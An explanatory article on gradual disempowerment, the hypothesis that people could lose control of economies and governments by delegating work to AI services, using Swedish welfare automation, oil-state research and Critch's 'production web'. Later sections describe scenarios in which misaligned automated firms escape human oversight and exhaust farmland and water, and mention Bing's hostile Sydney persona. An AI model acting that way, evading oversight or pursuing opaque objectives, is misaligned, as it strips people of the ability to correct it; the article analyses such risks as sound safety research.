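# Gradual disempowerment through delegation to non-agentic AI services

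## What AI services are, and how control can be lost without an opponent

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose the practical ability to steer their economy, government and culture by handing work to AI systems in many small steps. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental AI progress could lead to much the same outcome as the better-known scenario of an abrupt AI takeover, even without a coordinated attempt to seize power. The hypothesis is most puzzling when the systems have no aims. A translation tool, or a program that scores loan applications, does one job when somebody asks for it. If a society ran on thousands of such tools, there would be no adversary, and it is not obvious what people would be losing control to.

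### A benefits office buys software

Suppose a city office that pays social assistance buys a document reader, which pulls income and rent figures out of applicants' payslips and leases so that clerks no longer have to retype them. A year later an audit finds overpayments, and the office buys a tool that gives each application a fraud score, so that caseworkers can open the high-scoring ones first. Then it buys a drafting tool that writes the decision letter for a caseworker to edit and sign. By now the caseworker is mostly reading a file that software has assembled, ranked and worded. The fourth purchase removes the signature in simple cases, because staff were agreeing with the draft nearly every time. Each purchase had a sensible reason, usually shorter queues or a smaller budget, and nobody proposed that the office should stop deciding who gets help.

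Delegation means letting a system do a task or make a decision that a person used to handle. All four purchases are delegation, though what the office hands over changes along the way. The office delegates typing to the document reader, and later uses the fraud score to choose whose files to examine closely. That choice is less visible than typing, and the office delegates it well before anyone speaks of automatic decisions.

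The first three steps are an illustration, but the last has a real counterpart in Trelleborg, a municipality in southern Sweden. It has used automated decision-making for benefit applications since 2017, according to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Automated decision-making challenges trust in authorities*. The software was hardly AI, since it was a scripted program following fixed rules. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* reports that staff named it Ernst and introduced it as a digital co-worker. The Eticas Foundation, drawing on earlier work by AlgorithmWatch, reports that the city cut its caseworkers from 11 to 3 and did not tell applicants about the automation. The municipality also reported a substantial fall in the number of people receiving benefits. That figure alone doesn't show how many people found work,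 how many gave up applying, and how many the system wrongly refused.

Other Swedish municipalities have automated less of the process. Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance* describes offices where a program carries out part of the investigation and submits a proposed decision, which social workers may then review. According to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation, a development programme brought Trelleborg's approach to 14 other municipalities.

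The law was slower to change. Sweden's Local Government Act lets a municipal committee delegate its decisions to an employee. According to AlgorithmWatch, three years after Ernst's launch, only Trelleborg and its lawyers held that the committee could also delegate them to a program. Parliament had settled the question for state agencies in 2018 by changing a different statute.

### Services and agents

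An AI service is a system that performs a bounded task on request and has no continuing aims of its own. The usage comes from Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client". The client can be a person or another program, so one service can use another. The drafting tool in the benefits office, for example, is a client of the document reader. A glossary entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this debate, summarizes the idea as bounded results from bounded resources in bounded time.

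A service performs a bounded task but may draw on broad knowledge. In Drexler's example, the best translator would know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but would still just turn one text into another and stop. Some of the services in his scenario exceed any human expert.

An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish a system that stops after giving an answer from one that picks an intermediate step, acts, looks at the result and continues without asking for approval each time. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition beyond this rough picture, and most recent accounts treat agency as a matter of degree.

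The most detailed scale comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They compared seven definitions from computer science and identified four dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5: autonomy (how far the system acts without direction), efficacy (how much it can change in the world), goal complexity, and generality across tasks.

- A translation system takes in text and returns text. Whatever it changes in the world, it changes through a human reader.
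- A loan-scoring model predicts whether an applicant will repay. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people do not usually call systems of this kind agents, since they only predict or classify. But suppose the bank connects the score to software that rejects everyone below a cut-off. The model is the same as before and its efficacy has gone up. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw the same distinction between a financial adviser program that recommends trades and one that executes them.
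- A coding agent receives a task from an engineer, edits files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. It clearly pursues a goal over many steps. Even so, as Chai and Railton point out, people still set the end goals of most such systems, whose freedom covers sub-goals and plans.

These placements are approximate, as are the published grades, which rest on judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5, used only for chat, at level 2 for autonomy and efficacy and level 3 for goal complexity. They put Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools one level higher on all three. A Waymo driverless car reaches level 4 for autonomy but only level 2 for generality, lower than either of the other two systems, so the systems do not fall into a single order from service to agent. A model's position can also change when someone gives it new tools or permissions.

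Nothing in the benefits office would count as much of an agent, yet the office as a whole runs for years, with a budget and targets. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that institutional dependence can sustain a process even when no single model runs continuously.

### What counts as losing control

Control here means the practical ability to set aims, contest decisions and change arrangements. This definition follows Sienicki and Sienicki, who add that control does not require people to supervise every action or understand every component. A city council could automate all its benefit letters and keep control, provided that it can change an eligibility rule and see the change take effect, that a refused applicant can get the decision overturned, and that the office has a workable way to stop using the software. A council may lose this practical ability while keeping its legal authority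 over the rules, for example when the last person who understood how the thresholds produce refusals retires.

The idea of power needs the same care. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. He then distinguishes three ways in which people might end up disempowered:

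- Domination: someone or something holds illegitimate power over them. (A basketball coach has power over a team, but with its consent and for its benefit, so the team is not dominated.)
- Incapacitation: they lose the capacity to build decent day-to-day lives.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses influence over the direction of civilisation.

Domination always involves two parties, but a person can gain power-to, the power to do things, without anyone else losing it. Bales's example is a researcher who cures cancer and grows richer while everyone else gains too. It seems equally possible, though Bales does not develop the point, that people could lose power-to without anyone gaining it, which would be a loss of control without an opponent.

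Bales is writing about AI takeover. He assumes for argument's sake that AI systems seek and acquire power, though he guesses that they will not do so insatiably. He also thinks that systems with narrow goals, such as advising on one stock trade within the next minute, would have little reason to seize control of civilisation. In two footnotes, he allows that many narrow systems might still cumulatively incapacitate or disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to. He sets this possibility aside because modelling it would take a separate paper.

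Four conditions that discussions of this topic often run together are worth keeping apart.

*Dependence* means that an institution cannot readily do its work without a system. Trelleborg, with three caseworkers, probably depends on its software. But every city also depends on its power grid, and no one takes that as proof that citizens have lost control of their city.

*Temporary delegation* is delegation that people can still reverse in practice. For example, an office might try automatic decisions for a year while keeping its staff and its paper procedure. Sienicki and Sienicki state explicitly that neither dependence nor temporary delegation is enough for permanent disempowerment.

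*Relative disempowerment* is a loss of influence by people who stay prosperous. In the version Kulveit and colleagues describe, the labour share (the fraction of national income paid to people for work) gradually falls towards zero while people live well on investments or state transfers. Growth figures remain excellent throughout, but people lose their say in what the economy is for.

*Absolute disempowerment* means that people can no longer meet their basic needs, even in a rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. This is conjecture about a future economy, and the Swedish cases provide no evidence for or against it.

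Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to distinguish a loss of influence from a permanent one. $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$ runs from 0 to 1 and describes how much effective influence people have at time $t$. $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is the probability that people avoid permanent loss given some hazardous process, so the chance of permanent loss is $1 - Q_{\text{agency}}$. A country under emergency rule might have a low $H$ and, if its courts and parties survive, a high $Q$. Neither quantity has a calibrated scale, and the paper offers no estimates, so they are useful for keeping the two questions separate rather than for measurement. They also set out a sequence from the transfer of authority, through the erosion of human agency, to the loss of any realistic way to restore it, and insist that each step needs its own evidence. The Trelleborg case documents the transfer but provides little evidence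 about the later steps.

### Steering on purpose, and steering by being needed

People influence institutions in two ways, and delegation affects them differently. They exert *explicit influence* when they deliberately steer an institution, for example by voting, suing, going on strike, or no longer buying from a supermarket because of how it treats farmers. They have *implicit influence* when an institution cannot run without them. For example, a restaurant owner arranges the evening shifts around the cooks' childcare, even though they haven't campaigned for this, because the restaurant can't serve dinner without them.

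Kulveit and colleagues, who draw the distinction, say that implicit influence is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it absent. To show how much of the American economy involves people, they note that consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP and that payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. These figures measure participation, but the claim that participation is what keeps institutions serving people is a contested inference.

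Trelleborg's eleven caseworkers would have had some influence of this sort. A council that wanted to apply a harsh new rule needed them to apply it, and they could deliberately delay or talk to a journalist, whereas software does neither. Voters keep their explicit influence, at least on paper. However, caseworkers' discretion can also lead to prejudice or inconsistency, and a program applies a rule more closely to the way the council passed it.

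### How far this describes 2026

In 2019, Drexler could say that services such as translation, image recognition and search dominated the deployment of AI. Bounded services remain common, but the leading laboratories now sell agents as well, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agentic products. It is less clear how much these products do unsupervised. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) relays a survey by the software vendor Dynatrace, in which about half of large enterprises' agent projects were still trials or pilots and people verified 69% of the agents' decisions. This evidence is weak because it comes from a vendor and is reported at second hand. The same paper cites forecasts from the analyst firm Gartner that up to 40% of enterprise applications will include specialised agents by the end of 2026, but that firms will cancel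 more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. The idea of an economy made up of services alone is therefore partly a description, accurate enough for many benefits offices and loan desks, and partly a hypothesis about what would happen if bounded systems stayed the norm while taking over most work. The hypothesis is useful because it separates the effects of delegation from the dangers of systems with aims of their own.

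There are three main views of that case. Kulveit and colleagues hold that replacing people removes institutions' reason to serve them. A second view is that people would lose control only to misaligned systems, whose aims diverge from what their makers intended, or to ambitious people using obedient systems. The third, associated with Drexler, is that services leave people in charge. The disagreement is about whether people who choose among machine-made options still decide, whether narrow services slow the loss of control, whether people can undo delegation, and whether they would notice the loss and resist it.

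## The view that replacing people removes the reason institutions serve them

People in rich countries can buy coffee almost anywhere because farmers, agronomists, lorry drivers and baristas keep a long supply chain going, mostly for their own benefit. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to explain why the economy seems to serve people so well. It provides what consumers want because consumers have money, and most consumers have money because they can do useful work. They consider what would happen to the coffee supply, and to schools, courts and newspapers, if people's work stopped being useful.

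### The argument, premise by premise

The argument dates from January 2025. That July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, brought a version of it to the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, which defends a view instead of reporting an experiment. They list six claims. The argument also needs a premise about competition, which they defend at length but leave off their list, and which comes third here:

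1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce results that people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People's explicit and implicit influence keeps the results acceptable.
3. Where machines are cheaper or better, competition will push institutions to replace people, even if the people in charge would rather not.
4. As a system comes to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and its results can drift away from what people want.
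5. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
6. The systems affect one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others more likely.
7. If they drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

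The fourth premise is stronger than it may look, because people's explicit influence also depends on their being needed. A strike hurts an insurance company because claims pile up. If software settles the claims, the staff can still vote to strike and walk out, but customers may not notice.

The second premise has the least evidence, since no society has yet run without people's work. States funded mainly by oil revenue are the closest thing to a test, which is why they have become so important to this debate.

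### Wages, customers and firms

A person using a calculator still decides which sums are worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, think AI could make such decisions too, which would leave displaced workers with few other tasks to move into. Wages would then shrink as a share of income. Households would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what households want. In the simplified model they use to illustrate this, wages rise at first and then collapse, so the early effects could look encouraging.

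Firms would have several reasons to replace people with software. A company that has a person check every purchase order will be slower than a rival that does not. Training an accountant takes years, while copying an accounting program takes only computing power. An employer also faces minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, and Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that software carried few comparable costs. Finally, students avoid training for work they expect machines to do, and firms stop paying for that training, so skilled people become scarcer and the software becomes harder to do without. This can start when people merely expect the software to be good, before it is.

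*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on how AI could change the incentives of states and companies, describes how AI might replace the staff of a large office-based firm. In their scenario, a system in 2030 does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. At first, most firms don't sack anyone, but they hire fewer juniors as others leave or are promoted. Later versions of the system work better without juniors interrupting, and a bad quarter prompts layoffs. Managers go next, then senior managers. In the last stage, which Drago and Laine call their most speculative, a few boards replace the chief executive. The figures are illustrative, and Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulators, unions and sceptical investors could slow the process. Still, the scenario shows how a firm could lose its people without anyone having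 planned it. Firms train future managers by giving them simple tasks, so a firm that automates those tasks also stops teaching people how to run it.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning shares would preserve people's influence, even if income from those shares replaced wages. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost power to other people and did not fall into poverty, so the example supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment.

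### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

Governments have needed their citizens to pay taxes, fight and carry out decisions. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist who argued that this need was a major reason states became more responsive. A government that wants productive taxpayers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even autocracies have invested in education for their own purposes, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies two generations later.

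Soldiers and police also limit what a government can do to the population they come from, because they may refuse an order or stand aside while somebody else removes the government. Drago and Laine cite a much older example from MacInnes and colleagues' work on competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons and chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron allowed states to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons would have the opposite effect, because a ruler would need fewer willing people to win.

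Officials limit governments in more ordinary ways, as Trelleborg's caseworkers could when they applied the council's rules. Kulveit and colleagues see this as one reason governments will want the software, which doesn't take bribes, build its own power base or object to a policy on grounds of conscience. Citizens might also welcome some of these traits.

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. Drago and Laine use schools to illustrate what happens when people stop bringing in money. Parents would still want a human teacher for their children, but the government would no longer gain productive taxpayers by funding the school.

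The example assumes that governments fund schools mainly for the financial return. But governments also fund care for people with severe dementia, from whom they expect no such return. Drago and Laine name two other causes of the growth of humane government, Enlightenment ideas and affluence, and AI would presumably add to the affluence. Losing the financial return would therefore remove only one of several reasons for governments to serve people. How far the other reasons would suffice is an empirical question, which the essays address mainly by analogy with oil.

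### Ideas and the people who carry them

In the part of their argument about culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and stories as things that compete to spread, an approach they take from the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. A recipe or a method of settling disputes spreads partly because it helps the people who adopt it. Harmful ideas also spread, through people's weaknesses or by force, but until now they have needed living people to carry them, so a sect that ruins all its members eventually dies out. This has limited the damage, but the limit is very high, since ideologies that depended on people have still driven them to genocide.

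Kulveit and colleagues think AI could raise that limit further. If software writes, recommends and summarises most of what people read, then ideas that software handles easily will have an advantage. Companies could also test variants of a story or slogan faster than people learn to resist them. They already test variants on a small scale with A/B testing, showing users two versions and keeping the one that performs better.

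The paper's one real case is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, from a different company, behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues call the actual harm small. Sydney is an example of a cultural pattern that lasts because machines reproduce it easily, but it was mostly people who spread it early on, because they found it funny or alarming.

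A culture can also flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the present position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states where they live.

The cultural argument faces a difficulty that the economic one doesn't. Culture shapes what people want, so it is hard to say when a culture has drifted away from people's wishes. Someone who grows up with AI companions may sincerely prefer them to friends. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and answer that one can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. But elsewhere they define a well-aligned system as one that satisfies what people want, and a culture could meet either standard without meeting the other.

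### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct each other. A government can tax AI companies, and public opinion can turn against a government, but systems can also influence each other in harmful ways. They cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence both laws and attitudes. They add that the incentives to replace people operate in every system at once, so there may be no unaffected system left to correct the others. Andrew Critch earlier described a similar spiral, the "production web", in which automated companies trade mostly with one another.

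The most original point in this view is that a successful correction can do damage by shifting the burden from one system to another. Suppose that AI has replaced most of a country's workers, and parliament gives everyone a generous income out of taxes on AI companies. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer depends on taxing their earnings. This removes their economic leverage over the state and gives the state leverage over them. Their security then depends on the government continuing to treat them well when it has fewer practical reasons to do so.

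Other remedies can have the same effect. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains the power to decide what they may see. More direct democracy would give voters more control over the state, but it would also give more power to whoever shapes their opinions.

This shows how corrections could fail, but not that they would. If the connections between systems are neutral, they can also carry improvements. Tobacco companies eventually lost much of their fight to health campaigns, lawsuits and advertising bans. But that took decades, and the people who beat them had jobs, votes and newspapers.

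### Which steps need an agent

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours stresses in its profile of the problem that the AI systems in this scenario follow human directions. A board might try to overrule its AI advisers, see the share price fall because their advice was better than its own judgement, and stop trying. Kulveit and colleagues also conclude that the process could happen without AI acting as an agent. But in places they discuss AI systems that own themselves, control resources or take part in culture independently, and they do not systematically separate the steps that assume such systems from those that do not.

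Some steps in the argument require only a cheap substitute for human work, while others require an agent, or a system that owns or spends money on its own account. The grading below is a matter of judgement, especially in the rows marked "partly".

| Step in the argument | What it needs | Does it survive if every system is a narrow service? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replace workers, and household spending falls | Cheap substitutes | Yes |
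| Students and firms stop investing in skills | The expectation of cheap substitutes | Yes |
| Strikes lose their force | Cheap substitutes | Yes |
| Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages | Cheap substitutes | Yes |
| Software replaces officials who could refuse an order | Cheap substitutes | Yes |
| Machines replace soldiers and police | Services for surveillance, probably agents for fighting | Partly |
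| Decisions become too fast for people to follow | Services whose output takes effect without approval | Partly |
| Software influences which ideas spread | Cheap substitutes for writers and editors | Yes |
| AI systems develop a culture among themselves | Agents | No |
| AI systems become customers in their own right | Systems that spend money | No, unless companies fill the role |
| AI systems outbid people for land and energy | Systems that own money | No, unless owners or companies do the bidding |
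| Redistribution makes people depend on the state | Only the loss of wages and wage taxes | Yes |

The argument that people lose leverage over institutions applies almost unchanged to non-agentic services. If bounded programs take over the work of a country's translators, bookkeepers and claims handlers, the country loses the income tax they paid, whether or not the programs have aims. Together, the services would have to cover a very wide range of work, but each could remain narrow.

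The later steps, in which AI systems replace people as buyers and owners, do not apply in the same way to services. A translation service has no bank account and does not want to buy anything. Even if its data centre uses as much electricity as a town, a person or company pays the bill and expects something in return. In an economy of services, the concern that AI will outbid people for land becomes a concern that the owners of AI will outbid other people. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring an AI share of GDP, separate from labour and capital. This measure fits AI systems that have their own incomes, but a service's earnings belong to its owner.

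Ordinary customers could still drop out of the economy. Drago and Laine expect the powerful actors to be human, at least for a while, and to have plenty of uses for production, such as controlling territory, enriching shareholders and colonising Mars. An economy could keep growing by meeting their demand while most people bought very little and lost influence to these powerful people.

A company can own land, sign contracts and outlive its founders without being a person. If AI services did all the work in a group of companies that mostly owned one another, money might circulate among them without any person directing it. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about automated corporations that form a self-sufficient part of the economy. This is conjecture, and whether it could happen depends as much on company law as on AI.

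A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that if AI can do every job, it can also do the jobs in companies capable of developing chemical or biological weapons, so a fully automated economy would be dangerous for reasons unrelated to wages. This is a good objection to any scenario in which automation is complete and the world is otherwise calm. It applies less to the argument about leverage, because wage taxes and strikes would lose importance well before AI could do everything.

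### What oil states show

In a rentier state, the government gets its income largely from a resource, usually oil, and much less from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues mention such states as an illustration, while Drago and Laine base their argument on them. They argue that AI would give governments and companies an income that does not depend on ordinary people, and that these institutions would then neglect ordinary people as some oil states do.

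As a rough test, they suggest that this is happening if rich countries begin to rely on AI companies for government revenue the way some countries rely on oil or mining. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

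Norway is on that list and is one of the best-governed countries in the world, so revenue alone can't be decisive. The Congo is also a poor example, because the $24 trillion in minerals that Drago and Laine mention is untapped and so doesn't give the government income that would let it neglect its people. The World Bank passage they quote attributes the country's poverty to conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule.

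The statistical evidence goes back to Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, who studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule. The association held outside the Middle East, and for other minerals, but not for other kinds of commodity. Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each:

- Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and hand out favours, which dampens demands for democracy.
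- It pays for security forces that put down opposition.
- Growth that comes from oil doesn't bring the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democratic government.

The explanation about taxes applies most directly to AI. The explanation about security forces also applies, but differently, because an oil state uses its money to hire more soldiers and police, whereas AI might let a state manage with fewer.

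In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this line of research. In a reply, Andersen and Ross summarise their objections as reverse causality and omitted variables. An authoritarian government may depend on oil because it has driven away other industries, or a country's older history may explain both its government and its dependence. Haber and Menaldo collected data for 1800 to 2006 and followed each country over time, so fixed differences between countries could not produce the result. They found no association between growing reliance on resources and authoritarianism, and many of their tests suggested that resources help democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports a similar finding by Thad Dunning for Latin America, where oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours and dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise.

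Part of the disagreement comes from conflating whether oil makes democracies less democratic with whether it helps dictatorships survive. In the 2013 review *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross describes the evidence as robust for the narrower claim that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, find that windfalls have no effect on the political system in democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which similarly found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

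In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner count many hundreds of books and articles on the resource curse, whose claimed effects now include weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. Malik (2017), in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, proposes a broader definition of rents that includes foreign aid, remittances and what governments gain by manipulating the economy. If a government licensed a few AI companies and lived off their profits, that income would fit Malik's definition better than one that covers only oil.

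These findings suggest that a dictator with an independent income probably lasts longer, and AI might provide such an income. But the findings give little reason to think that an established democracy would fail just because its tax base had moved from wages to AI profits.

Oil is an imperfect test in both directions, however. Oil states still need people as soldiers, clerks and engineers, and their governments know that the oil will run out, which gives them a reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine expect AI to keep improving and eventually to replace the soldiers and clerks too, so they think its effect would be stronger. But a government that lives on taxes from AI companies would depend on a few firms, which, unlike oil deposits, could bargain with it or leave.

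Where a state gets its income may only partly explain how well it serves its people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had slightly more than $8,000 in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threat of revolt, which pushes some rulers to spend on welfare. If that is right, people can retain leverage even when the state does not need their money, as long as they can threaten the ruler. Drago and Laine doubt that this would still work against a state with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

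### Pensioners

Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. Retirees vote, are organised, and have legally enforceable claims. If a group this large can keep its political power without working, perhaps everyone could.

A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners live among people who do work. Workers pay for pensions and expect to draw them later, and the judges and officials who uphold pension law have retired parents. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that democratic procedures may continue while meaning less. Politicians could still pass laws while relying on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. A vote protects pensioners only if people and systems carry out its result faithfully.

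This reply limits the objection without refuting it. Pensioners show that a group can keep its protection for decades after its work has stopped being useful, but no country has tested whether a whole population could. Norway is some evidence that a democracy can handle a large income that citizens did not earn, but its people still work, and it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine similarly say that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. The example of pensioners rules out only the simple version of the argument, in which a government abandons people as soon as they stop paying their way.

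### Institutions that were already impersonal

In a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe markets, bureaucracies and even democracies as social technologies that people built to manage relations among millions of strangers. These systems work by discarding information. A price, a census category or an opinion poll reduces a complicated reality to something people can act on, which Farrell and Shalizi call a coarse-graining. The systems have no intentions, and they often operate without regard to what particular people want, and sometimes against it.

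Farrell and Shalizi criticize predictions about artificial general intelligence rather than Kulveit and colleagues' argument specifically, but their account suggests an objection to it. If people have lived for two centuries among vast systems that do not care about them, it is unclear what AI would take away.

In one of their examples, traders in nineteenth-century Chicago needed standard grades of grain so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. The grades were crude, and the owners of grain elevators learned to mix good grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, or organising against a system that looked merely technical. Although it involved no AI, the episode has much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, including rules that the people affected cannot understand.

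This objection weakens the argument less than it first seems to, because the argument does not assume that institutions care about people. Its premise is that even indifferent institutions have to keep people fed, trained and reasonably willing, because they depend on people's work. The Chicago grain elevator operators could cheat farmers but still needed them, whereas an indifferent institution that no longer needed anybody would be new.

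Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI can replace bureaucracies wholesale, which bears more directly on the argument. Officials spend much of their time choosing between goals that have no common measure. In the 1930s, the Work Projects Administration in the United States had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving immediate help to the unemployed. Optimisation can't settle such a choice, because the disagreement is about what to optimise. Farrell and Shalizi add that statistical models achieve good average performance by performing worse in rare cases. An official who meets an unusual case can use it to rethink what the rule is for, whereas a program may misclassify it with great confidence. They also expect officials to keep manipulating whatever their superiors use to monitor them. In China, provincial administrators have distorted the economic statistics by which Beijing judges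 them, and if Beijing turns to reports written by language models, they will try to influence those instead.

Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to make bureaucracies less controllable than either critics or enthusiasts suppose, though they call this a hesitant bet. If they are right, people will keep a role in government for longer than Kulveit and colleagues fear, and struggles over AI will look like ordinary politics, with officials, companies and citizens each trying to use the technology to their advantage.

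However, institutions sometimes replace people with systems that do the job worse. Farrell and Shalizi themselves describe how DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the American federal administration, applied language models to open-ended government tasks, often very badly. If a finance minister cares mostly about cost, a program that handles ordinary cases cheaply may be enough to replace an office's staff, even if it fails unusual applicants whom an experienced official would have recognised.

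## The view that control is lost only through misaligned systems or ambitious people

On this view, delegation leads to a lasting loss of control only if some systems are misaligned or some people use obedient systems to take power from others. If every AI service did what its owner wanted, a bank, a ministry and a pensioner could each instruct their software to protect their money and warn them before they lost the power to change course. They might do very little work themselves, but it is hard to see how all of them could end up powerless.

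People who hold this view can accept most of what Kulveit and colleagues say about firms replacing workers, but they deny that replacement is enough to make humans lose control. Most shareholders do no work for the company that pays them dividends, and obedient software would give the company no new reason to stop paying. The most thorough test of the view is a 2021 argument between two AI safety researchers, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, about a story in which companies automate themselves out of human control.

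### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagined how humanity might die out without any single person or machine causing it. The main version goes like this:

1. Several software companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them.
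2. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so firms in nearly every industry adopt the software.
3. The most automated firms negotiate fastest and trade more and more with one another. Suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and robotic factories form a chain of production that needs nothing from outside. One firm develops an assistant that does engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years most of the human workers have left, with generous retirement packages.
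4. The firms sell people plenty of cheap goods. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a useful paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Courts find no harm, because competition law looks at consumer welfare and consumers are doing well.
5. People finally become certain that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs, so nobody can stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

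All of this is conjecture. Critch varied the details but kept the same ending to make a point about structure. In one variant, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep the firms' business, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow or fall behind.

Critch calls such a process agent-agnostic, because it continues no matter who or what fills its roles. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to divert that friend alone.

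Critch argues that competition works as a control loop, correcting departures from a course as a thermostat corrects the temperature. A firm that keeps its slower human managers loses business to a firm that doesn't. Shutting down one reckless company would only let another take its place. Critch therefore considers it necessary both to reduce competitive pressure and to make individual systems safer.

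One commenter objected that firms in the story always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can turn against a firm that automates too much. This gives people more time than the story suggests, but it doesn't obviously change the direction in which competition pushes firms.

### What an obedient firm would do with its money

In the discussion under the post, Christiano accepted the automation but asked how the firms in the story lose the aim of benefiting their shareholders. He argued that a firm whose systems were loyal to its shareholders would also automate fully, join the same network and produce just as efficiently, but would then pay its shareholders or spend the money on whatever they asked for. If drinking water ran short, they would presumably ask for water. A loyal automated chief executive who saw disaster coming would also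 discuss it with the board.

Misalignment most likely enters Critch's story where he describes the firms' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned early on to produce profitable business practices. Christiano read this as an admission that the firms were misaligned. Critch said he would have called them "imperfectly aligned", but he accepted "misaligned".

His main reply described company boards whose automated chief executives always obey them. At first, a board meets its executive regularly and corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law.

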